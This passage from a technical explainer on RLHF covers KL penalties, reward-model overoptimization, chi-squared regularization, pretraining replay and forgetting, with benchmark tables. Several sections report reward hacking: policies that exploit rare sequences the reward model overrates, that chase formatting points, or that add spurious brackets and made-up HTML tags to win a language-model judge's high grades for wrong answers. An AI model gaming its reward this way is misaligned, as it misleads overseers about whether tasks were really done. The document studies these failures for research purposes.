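In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its true quality can hardly have improved. A larger β would not help, because it would only make rarer, more extreme responses relatively more favorable. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same construction requires more KL divergence as t grows, about 500 nats with a score of 100 and 5,000 with a score of 1,000.

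The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning. If a response has a probability of one in a billion and training doesn't make it more likely, the chance that it appears even once in such a run is about 1 in 4,000. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the proxy reward and the KL distance are more likely to grow large together, which could still bring real improvement.

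They are more worried about methods that adjust β automatically to hold the KL distance at a fixed target. A policy that has reached the target can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. To stay at the target, it must then either exploit the reward model less often or give up some of the improvement in its ordinary answers. When the exploits score very highly, giving up that improvement lowers the proxy reward much less than exploiting less often would.

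### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia, were heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a bell curve, but statistical tests were inconclusive about whether it was heavy in the strict sense.

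Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a search that altered sequences token by token to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored only about two points above the average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. If the scores followed a bell curve, the same 13 nats could raise the average reward by about 5 standard deviations. With this reward model, exploiting rare sequences therefore gained very little reward for the KL distance it required.

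The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and measured the scores rather than the errors in them. Both reward models are also small and date from 2023. The result makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for overoptimization in similar models, but it is weak evidence about much larger reward models or other types of reward.

Kwa and colleagues argue that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty should raise true quality without limit. This generalizes the earlier example of random noise, in which the gold reward kept rising at two thirds of the proxy's pace, but it doesn't explain why Gao's curves fall. Since real policies do overoptimize, the researchers conclude that errors probably depend on quality, with the responses that the reward model overrates also tending to be worse.

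Reward model errors that average out to zero at every level of quality can still make high scores unreliable. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve, and that the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for average ones, where the noise has twice the standard deviation of quality. Almost all of the highest scores then go to average responses with large positive errors. However hard a policy optimizes the score, true quality stays within about one standard deviation of its starting value. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, as early stopping would, but it can't make high scores more reliable.

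Capping the reward is one way to rule out the heavy-tailed case, but a cap can cause harm when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an automated stock trader, which would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses if its reward treated them like moderate ones.

### A penalty that charges more for rare responses

Another option is to replace KL with a measure that rises faster when a policy favours responses the reference policy almost never produces. The chi-squared divergence is one such measure:

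χ²(π‖π₀) = E[ ( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1 )² ]

with the average taken over responses from the reference policy. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For the four policies in the table of faulty responses, KL falls towards zero, while chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 100,000, 1 million and 100 million. In general, moving from π₀ to π can't change the average error in the reward by more than the error's standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared. This holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as their standard deviation is finite.

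A chi-squared penalty also changes the shape of the best policy. With a KL penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. With a chi-squared penalty, it grows in a straight line:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · ( 1 + c·r(x, y) )

Here r is the score measured in standard deviations from the average, and c is larger when the penalty is weaker. The average proxy reward under this policy is c, and the gain in gold reward is c times the correlation between proxy and gold among the reference policy's responses. With a correlation of 0.8, the gold reward rises by 0.8 standard deviations for every standard deviation of proxy reward. The tails of the error and its dependence on quality make no difference.

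The exact result holds only when optimization is weak, because under stronger optimization the formula would give some responses negative probabilities. If the worst response scores 3 standard deviations below the average, this happens once c exceeds 1/3. Beyond that point, the policy gives the worst responses zero probability, and the guarantee is weaker.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the supervised model. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, a run whose true reward has peaked and fallen, but is still above the supervised model's, is overoptimized but has not reward hacked. The paper proves that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared term gives a lower bound on the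 improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation needs less regularization.

Their penalty also differs from the usual one in comparing the situations that two policies end up in, as well as the actions they choose. Turning a steering wheel slightly further is a small change in action, but it can take a car off the road. This matters less for a language model, because the situation is just the prompt and the text so far, and the KL distance over whole responses already equals the sum of the token-by-token distances.

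Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and on RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy was the vehicles' average speed and the true goal was a short total commute. Penalties on situations gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions in all the environments. Chi-squared often gave a higher true reward than KL, and its results depended less on the exact coefficient. This lower sensitivity is useful because engineers usually can't measure the true reward when they choose a coefficient.

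Huang and colleagues also proposed a chi-squared penalty in 2024, for a method similar to DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical. There is therefore still little experimental evidence for a chi-squared penalty in RLHF, and it comes from models that predate 2025.

### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a program can often replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. This makes the main reason for a KL penalty much weaker, because that reason is that a reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text. Checking a final answer gives the same result however strange the reasoning before it is. The reward also has a fixed maximum, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

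*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that recent work of this kind has mostly dropped the KL penalty so that models can move further from their starting point. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from 2025, were trained without it. Kimi K2's developers, also in 2025, kept it to make training more stable.

Learning to answer correctly doesn't in itself require much KL distance. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that keeps only the correct solutions, in their original proportions, is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, away from it. The distance rises to 6.9 nats if the reference policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With β at 0.02 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the penalties would be 0.05 and 0.14 points.

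But long reasoning accumulates many other small changes. If a policy writes a solution of 5,000 tokens and each token adds 0.02 nats on average, the total is 100 nats. With β at 0.02, a penalty summed over the tokens would subtract 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. In ProRL, a 2025 method for long runs of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the penalty eventually overwhelmed the reward, so the method resets the reference policy when the reward stops improving.

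The results of the gradient regularization experiments depended heavily on the checker. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, which contains school math problems. In one set of runs, a fixed rule checked the answers. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy actually solved.

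| Parameters | Checker | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion | Language model | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Language model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the penalty made the smaller model worse and had almost no effect on the larger one. With the language model as judge, the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy only slightly, but the larger model solved almost nothing without it. The experiments used a single untuned value, β = 0.05, so a smaller coefficient might have done less harm to the smaller model trained with the rule.

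A rule can also reward the wrong thing. In these runs, a correct answer earned up to 2 points, while formatting checks, such as whether the reasoning and answer were between the required tags, added up to 3 more. A policy could therefore earn more than half of the maximum reward without solving any problems. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy optimized too much for formatting, and its accuracy suffered.

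On MATH, a harder set of problems, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty for 1,000 steps. Accuracy rose in every difficulty group over the first 250 steps. Over the remaining 750, it rose further only on the easiest problems, from 87.0% to 87.9%, and fell in every other group, including from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. The researchers regard this as a form of reward hacking, since easy problems are the simplest way to earn reward. The decline could equally be ordinary forgetting, and they did not train with a KL penalty on this task for comparison.

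The language model judge was much easier to exploit. Policies trained without a penalty learned to add superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge gave them high grades for wrong answers. In the smaller model's unpenalized run, the judge's grades kept rising long after the real accuracy had peaked. Stopping at that peak would have avoided much of the damage, but it could be identified only with GSM8K's rule-based check, not from the grades alone.

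## Why does pretraining text restore skills that a stronger KL penalty does not?

In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, the pretraining term in PPO-ptx restored most of the skills lost to the alignment tax, while a KL penalty 100 times stronger than the default did not. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining term applies to much more varied text.

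### Which stage of training caused the loss

Ouyang and colleagues ran public benchmarks on GPT-3 and the models they made from it. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The scores for SQuADv2 and DROP, the two reading tests, measure word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. The translation score counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the model chooses which of four endings fits a passage, and the score is the percentage of correct choices.

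| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning appears to have caused most of the drop in scores. On SQuADv2, the supervised model scored about 4 points below GPT-3, and the plain PPO policy scored another 14 points lower. On DROP, the supervised model lost no points and the PPO policy lost 8. Translation scores fell by 5 points with supervised training and by another 8 or 9 with PPO. HellaSwag was the only benchmark on which the supervised model had the lowest score.

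PPO-ptx recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and French, where it remained 2 and 3 points below GPT-3. It recovered a smaller share when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the supervised model 15.79, plain PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. Most of the loss was already present in the supervised model, and PPO-ptx recovered very little of it.

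Comparing the columns shows only roughly which training stage caused a loss, because reinforcement learning started from a more lightly trained model than the supervised one in the table. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models too, plain PPO probably caused the loss on SQuADv2. The supervised model in the table scored 46.62, 12 points below GPT-3, and plain PPO scored 48.11, so these scores alone suggest that supervised training caused the whole loss. But in the 512,000-episode run described earlier, the policy began above GPT-3 on both reading tests, so the model that entered reinforcement learning had not suffered this loss.

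The largest policy lost the most compared with GPT-3 models of the same size. Plain PPO scored 10 points lower on SQuADv2 with 6 billion parameters and 18 points lower with 175 billion. On French translation, the gaps were 6 and 13 points, and the largest PPO policy translated worse than the 6-billion-parameter one.

Some of the tax may be a change of style rather than a loss of skill. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A policy that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right but gets only about half marks, because most of its words aren't in the expected answer. Policies trained to please people may well write full sentences like this. HellaSwag avoids the problem because it is scored only by comparing the probabilities the model gives to four endings. The plain PPO policy still scored 3 points below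 GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so style is unlikely to explain the entire tax.

### Two attempts to restore the scores

Ouyang and colleagues tried two remedies on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, starting with varying the pretraining coefficient γ. When γ was 20 or more, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered, and the reward model's score on held-out prompts fell only slightly. Changing γ affected one of these benchmarks more than the other. A value of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes, and the labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact choice.

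The researchers chose the coefficient using SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery on those two tests partly reflects that tuning. French translation is a fairer check because it played no part in the choice. On that test, PPO-ptx at 175 billion parameters still recovered 10 of the 13 points that plain PPO had lost.

The second sweep set γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient β as high as 2.0. Neither reading score fully recovered at any value of β, and the strongest penalties cut the reward sharply. Some loss of reward is expected mathematically from a stronger penalty. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also reports a higher final reward at smaller values of β, over a narrower range of 0.05 to 0.3.

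A KL penalty can't restore skills that its reference model has lost, but that doesn't explain the result in this sweep, where the reference was GPT-3 itself, with its original scores intact. Results were similar with the usual reference, the model from which reinforcement learning starts.

With β at 2, the earlier bell-curve estimate places the optimum only an eighth of a nat from the reference. If the runs came near that optimum, the policy answered customers' prompts almost exactly as GPT-3 would but still did worse than GPT-3 on reading tests. The runs may have ended before the policy got that close, though, because it started from a fine-tuned model and had to move back towards GPT-3.

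This is the most direct comparison of the two remedies, but it covers one small model from 2022 and two reading tests. It does not show whether a strong penalty would preserve skill in French or work better in a larger model.

### The text that each term acts on

Because OpenAI's prompts were overwhelmingly English, the KL penalty could protect French only through the weights that French shares with English.

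A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how weak that protection can be. Suppose the model's answers to English instructions depend only on the sum u + 0.1v, while its French depends only on v. If training lowers v by 3 and raises u by 0.3, the sum stays the same, so the KL distance on English instructions is zero, and so is the penalty, whatever the value of β. But if v is added to the log-odds of the correct next word in French, a correct word that had a probability of 95% before the change has a probability of 49% after it.

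A real language model has billions of weights, so many combinations of weight changes barely affect its answers to instructions but alter its behaviour elsewhere. Noise in the updates can cause these changes, and so can the reward if the changes that improve English answers also disturb the model's French. A larger β increases the penalty only on changes that show up in answers to the training prompts.

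The pretraining term directly corrects the model's French if the pretraining text includes French. In the toy model, its pull on v is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct word. That value rises from 0.05 at the start to 0.51 after the change, so the pull becomes about ten times stronger as the skill decays.

The pretraining term is itself a KL penalty of a kind. If p is the distribution of pretraining text, the average of log π(z) over that text equals

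−KL(p‖π) − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the text, a constant that training can't change. Maximizing the term therefore minimizes a KL divergence. It differs from the usual penalty in the text it covers and in the order of the two distributions. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) applies the same identity to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A KL penalty with the reference policy first amounts to training on the reference policy's own responses, so the paper treats it as a form of *replay*, the general name for mixing old data into new training.

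The order matters because the usual penalty averages over responses the policy generates. If the policy has almost stopped producing a response, it rarely appears in a batch, so training can't correct its probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this for an idealized model that should keep an old skill while learning a new one. Training on the model's own output is well suited to keeping the old skill when averaged over all possible samples, but an actual batch may contain no examples of that skill, and the update then works as if only the new task existed.

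With InstructGPT's batches of 512 responses, a behaviour that the policy shows once in a thousand responses would be missing from 60% of batches, and one that it shows once in ten thousand would be missing from 95%. Replay adds examples of the old skill to the batches no matter how rarely the policy now produces them. The paper adjusts the weights of these examples so that replay changes what each batch contains but not the objective that training optimizes on average. PPO-ptx uses a simpler method, adding the pretraining text as a separate goal, which changes the objective and can conflict with the reward.

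### How much pretraining text to use

Besides γ, engineers must choose how many passages of pretraining text the policy trains on for each response it generates. OpenAI used eight passages per response. For each minibatch of 64 responses, it computed the PPO gradient and then the gradient from 512 pretraining passages, multiplied the second by γ (27.8), and added the two before updating the weights.

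Increasing the ratio at a fixed γ makes the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy without changing its average. If the passages are independent, the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. A ratio of 4 therefore gives 41% more noise than a ratio of 8, and a ratio of 32 gives half as much. Multiplying the gradient by 27.8 also multiplies its noise by 27.8.

| Passages per response | Result |
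|---|---|
| 4 | The policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text during training |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without pretraining text |
| 32 | Preliminary runs got better human ratings, but training took several times longer |

At a ratio of 4, the policy got worse at predicting pretraining text, the ability the pretraining term was meant to preserve. Noise in the term's gradient probably moved the weights faster than its average pull could correct. Ouyang and colleagues chose a ratio of 8 as a compromise between speed and performance on pretraining text. An engineer who copies γ = 27.8 but uses less text to save time may therefore get much less protection than OpenAI did.

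They also mixed pretraining text into the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, trying shares of 0%, 10% and 50%. Policies that started from the 10% models were rated best, though the differences were small.

### What the pretraining text costs

On customers' prompts, labelers liked the answers of PPO-ptx, which adds pretraining text, about as much as those of plain PPO. The exception was that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts written for the original GPT-3.

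Truthfulness declined more. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the percentage of true answers when each prompt included six example questions with answers.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

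For the smallest model, the pretraining text erased the gain in truthfulness, leaving the policy slightly less truthful than GPT-3. The gap between plain PPO and PPO-ptx shrank to 4 points in the largest model, but it was 33 points for the same model when the prompt also asked it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. With that instruction and no example questions, PPO-ptx did better on a stricter measure, giving answers that were both true and informative 49.4% of the time, against 38.2% for plain PPO. How much truthfulness is lost by adding pretraining text therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

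The likely cause is that internet text repeats many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A term that rewards the policy for predicting such text reinforces popular errors as well as useful skills, such as French. Results on CrowS-Pairs also suggest that the term restores the model's earlier behaviour in general. This test measures how undecided a model is between two sentences that differ only in the social group they suggest. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.410 with no added instruction, plain PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413, so the pretraining text returned the score almost exactly to its original value.

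### A conflicting result from Qwen

A year after InstructGPT, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Alibaba also used a pretraining gradient to train their Qwen chat models. In *Qwen Technical Report*, they agree with OpenAI that the coefficient needs care. Too large a coefficient held back the policy's progress on the reward model and made the final model less well aligned, while too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax. They also found that the term worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data, which fits OpenAI's experience with the ratio of 4.

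They disagree with OpenAI about the KL penalty. With their reward model, the penalty alone prevented losses on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, and fell short only on code and mathematics. OpenAI's penalty had failed to prevent losses on reading comprehension.

Bai and colleagues give no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the effects is unknown. Their β of 0.04 isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's default of 0.02, because they also rescaled the rewards during training. They limit their conclusion to one reward model. Qwen's pretraining data also included instruction data, whereas GPT-3 learned mostly from plain web text. If a model's reading skills and its answers to instructions share more weights, a penalty on the answers should protect the reading skills better. That would explain why the two findings differ, though neither team tested it.

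### Replay in later reinforcement learning

The training recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) follows InstructGPT in using pretraining text to reduce the alignment tax. *Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps the pretraining term but uses Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because the original pretraining data was not accessible. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the same substitution.

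Their formula looks like InstructGPT's, but it uses example answers to instructions instead of pretraining text. These examples are much the same kind of text that the KL penalty already covers. Training on them may keep the policy's answers from degenerating, but it does not directly protect skills that are missing from the examples.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, trained with reinforcement learning on real and simulated tasks. According to an online explainer, *kimi K2*, the reinforcement learning stage included a pretraining-style loss to preserve knowledge from high-quality data. Such a loss is therefore still used in at least one large system, though this does not show how much it helped.

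In a newer setting, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Reasoning Gains*) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They trained it mainly to reason about images, with rewards for correct answers. In some runs they also replayed general data, such as locating objects in pictures and reading printed text. Most runs had no KL penalty, and one combined replay with a penalty of β = 0.01. Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each goal during training.

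| Test | Before RL | Reasoning only | Equal mix | Equal mix and KL penalty | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking objects in images (LISA) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 65.08 | 67.24 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.56 | 39.72 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 33.98 | 40.83 |
| Academic questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | 25.55 | 33.87 | 31.91 | 29.59 | 34.15 |

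Training on reasoning alone lowered the model's score on marking objects by 7.5 points, and training on an equal mix of old and new data restored it. The mix also reduced the improvement in mathematics by almost 5 points, probably because each batch had less reasoning data. Replay without reweighting did not help with reading text in images, even though the replayed data included that task. Forgetting was limited even without the old data. The model trained only on reasoning scored below its starting point on two of the nine tests and improved on the other seven, including some that were not about reasoning.

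The penalty did not help the equal mix on LISA and further lowered both reasoning scores, though reading text improved slightly. Because every run with a penalty also had replay, the experiment can't show what a KL penalty would do alone. Phan and colleagues advise against relying on one because, as noted above, developers compute it on the current task.

RECAP appears to avoid the loss in mathematics. It scores each goal on how much it has recently improved and how much it fluctuates, and gives more weight to goals with a higher total. A goal that the policy has already mastered, such as formatting its answers correctly, therefore loses weight. But the adjustments are small. Late in training, the reasoning reward had a fluctuation score of about 0.3, which under the default settings gives it only 6% more weight than a perfectly steady goal with the same recent improvement. Such small changes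 probably don't explain the whole gap of nearly 5 points between RECAP and the equal mix, and some of the gap may be chance variation between runs.

Researchers have also used replay in training that follows or surrounds reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on the student's own responses. The teacher has already been through reinforcement learning on school mathematics. For replay, the researchers added coding prompts on which the student learned to match its original base model instead. This raised five of eight scores outside the training task and lowered the school mathematics score by 0.18 points. The largest reported gain was 6.67 points on a 2025 mathematics competition with 30 problems, or about two more problems solved per attempt.

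During reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model tends to settle on a few ways of solving a problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counters this with replay, which means storing correct solutions and continuing to train on them. Replay preserved more varied solutions than comparison runs that had the same starting model, number of updates (3,072) and number of new responses, but no training signal from the stored solutions. Replay can protect only the kinds of solution already stored and doesn't produce new ones, just as InstructGPT's pretraining term can't protect a language that is absent from its pretraining text.

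### Reasons to leave it out

Some models lose no skills worth restoring during RLHF. Anthropic's 2022 study covered models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, RLHF lowered the smaller models' benchmark scores but improved those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly every test, without any pretraining text. In InstructGPT, the largest policy lost the most, so size alone doesn't remove the alignment tax. The two studies used different data and training methods, and it's unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

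A second reason is that reinforcement learning may do little damage to existing skills in the first place. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using tasks in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. The models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their existing skills and learned the new task at least as well. The researchers traced the advantage to training on the model's own responses, not to the KL penalty. If that holds for a given project, replay doubles the training time to fix a small problem. It did not hold for InstructGPT, whose largest plain PPO policy scored below the supervised model on both reading tests and in French.

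Developers can also widen the range of tasks in reinforcement learning. MiMo-VL, another model for images and text, was trained on checkable answers and human preferences together. Phan and colleagues found that its scores stayed close to those of its supervised starting point on general tests where several reasoning-only models had declined, and they suspect the broader training is the reason. When a policy is trained on many tasks, the rewards and any KL penalty apply to all of them, which removes much of the need for separate pretraining text.

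Lacking the original data is now less of an obstacle. Marek and colleagues note that a language model can write text resembling its own pretraining data, which can serve as replay. In their fine-tuning experiments, replaying pretraining data allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting, though some remained when a model was too small to hold both the old and the new material. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical use of replay in supervised training. Jupiter-N's developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose training data is public, and combined some of that data with new examples written by the unmodified model, aimed at the skills they wanted to keep.

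Replay may also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target subject. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. With 8-billion-parameter models, it raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The benefit was larger when pretraining had included less text on the target subject. These gains come from supervised training with scarce data, and the same benefit may not appear in RLHF, where the policy can always generate more responses. Both OpenAI and Qwen also found that too much weight on pretraining text slowed progress on the reward.

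## Does distance from the starting model predict how much is forgotten?

Distance partly predicts forgetting. In most comparisons, a policy that has moved further from its starting model on the new task has also lost more of its old skills. But a small KL distance on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps those skills, and penalizing that distance may do little to preserve them.

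In Gao's experiments, gold reward depended on KL distance and hardly at all on the penalty used to limit it. If forgetting worked the same way, an engineer could estimate the alignment tax from the KL distance without running benchmarks. It also wouldn't matter whether a penalty, a lower learning rate or an early stop had kept the distance small.

### Evidence for a link

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that distance from the starting model predicts how much is forgotten. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts, with answers or demonstrations from other sources. For each method, they trained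 dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including HellaSwag and a coding test.

At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning policies kept nearly all their old skills, while the supervised models lost more of them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop in performance on other tasks.

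To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to label images of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate.

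Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.18 to each of the five even labels and 0.10 in total to the odd ones. Three policies that are always right can be at very different distances from this starting point. One that always answers "0" is 1.71 nats away, one that answers "0" or "4" with equal probability is 1.02 nats away, and one that spreads its answers evenly over the five even labels is 0.11 nats away.

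The table shows how well various measures of change predicted forgetting in this network, using a quadratic fit.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 96% |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 80% |
| Change in weights, with more influential weights counting more | 58% |
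| Change in internal activations (root of summed squares) | 55% |
| Change in weights (sum of absolute changes) | 34% |

For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

A good fit doesn't prove that distance causes forgetting, so they also changed the distance directly. They found the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the network's starting probabilities and used it for supervised training. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

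### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on responses the current policy has just written. With rewards of 0 and 1, it raises the probability of correct responses that the policy already produces. If training drops the incorrect responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, the result is the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to this policy under idealized conditions, which neural networks don't generally satisfy. Supervised training instead pulls the model towards the supplied answers, even if the model assigns them low probability.

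Another experiment tested whether learning from wrong answers could explain the difference. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from wrong answers written by another model, forgot roughly as much as supervised training.

The proof doesn't apply to RLHF with a learned reward model. A 0-or-1 reward can't increase further once every response is correct, but a learned reward nearly always can, so without a penalty, training still favors further changes to the policy. On-policy training may still change the model less along the way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stop near the starting model.

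### Later tests of the rule

Chen and colleagues replicated the comparison between supervised training and reinforcement learning. When they trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on general knowledge questions, supervised training lowered the average score on other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it by 0.2. When they trained it on arithmetic puzzles, the average fell by 36.4 points with supervised training and rose by 0.5 with GRPO. The supervised models forgot less at a learning rate ten times lower, but they then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

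In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, KL divergence from the starting model did not always track forgetting. GRPO also had similar trade-offs between gains and losses with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and with no penalty, except for Llama models trained to follow precise instructions. Neither result contradicts the finding that models forget less with on-policy training. Supervised training recovered most of that benefit when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass over the data.

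Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy. Older benchmarks may have been in the pretraining data, which would make the skills they test hard to lose. So the researchers trained Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in percent. GSPO is related to GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

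| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning caused forgetting here, though only about half as much as supervised training. On eleven other benchmarks, the average score fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with unpenalized GRPO and to 44.9 with supervised training.

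Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty holds back learning without reliably preventing forgetting. Their 4-billion-parameter results are more favorable to the penalty, which reduced the accuracy lost to forgetting by more than 4 points and lowered initial accuracy by less than 1 point. But nearly all of the final advantage came from navigation, where the penalized model scored 32.7% and the unpenalized one 15.3%. On puzzles, the penalized model did worse. Luo and colleagues also describe *RL's Razor* as attributing the resistance to forgetting partly to a KL penalty, although its main runs didn't use one.

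Some theoretical work now assumes the rule. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses it to show that a poorly matched teacher causes extra forgetting, so that result isn't evidence for the rule.

### Why did a larger penalty fail in InstructGPT?

When OpenAI raised β, the KL penalty coefficient, to 100 times its usual value, InstructGPT's scores did not fully recover. They should have if a small KL distance protected old skills. Some of the possible explanations fit the evidence better than others.

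One is that both the penalty and the proposed rule measure KL on the wrong prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B · √( K/2 )

where B is the range of the reward and K is the KL divergence over whole responses, measured on the *old* task's prompts with the old policy first. For a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Distance on the new prompts gives no such protection unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

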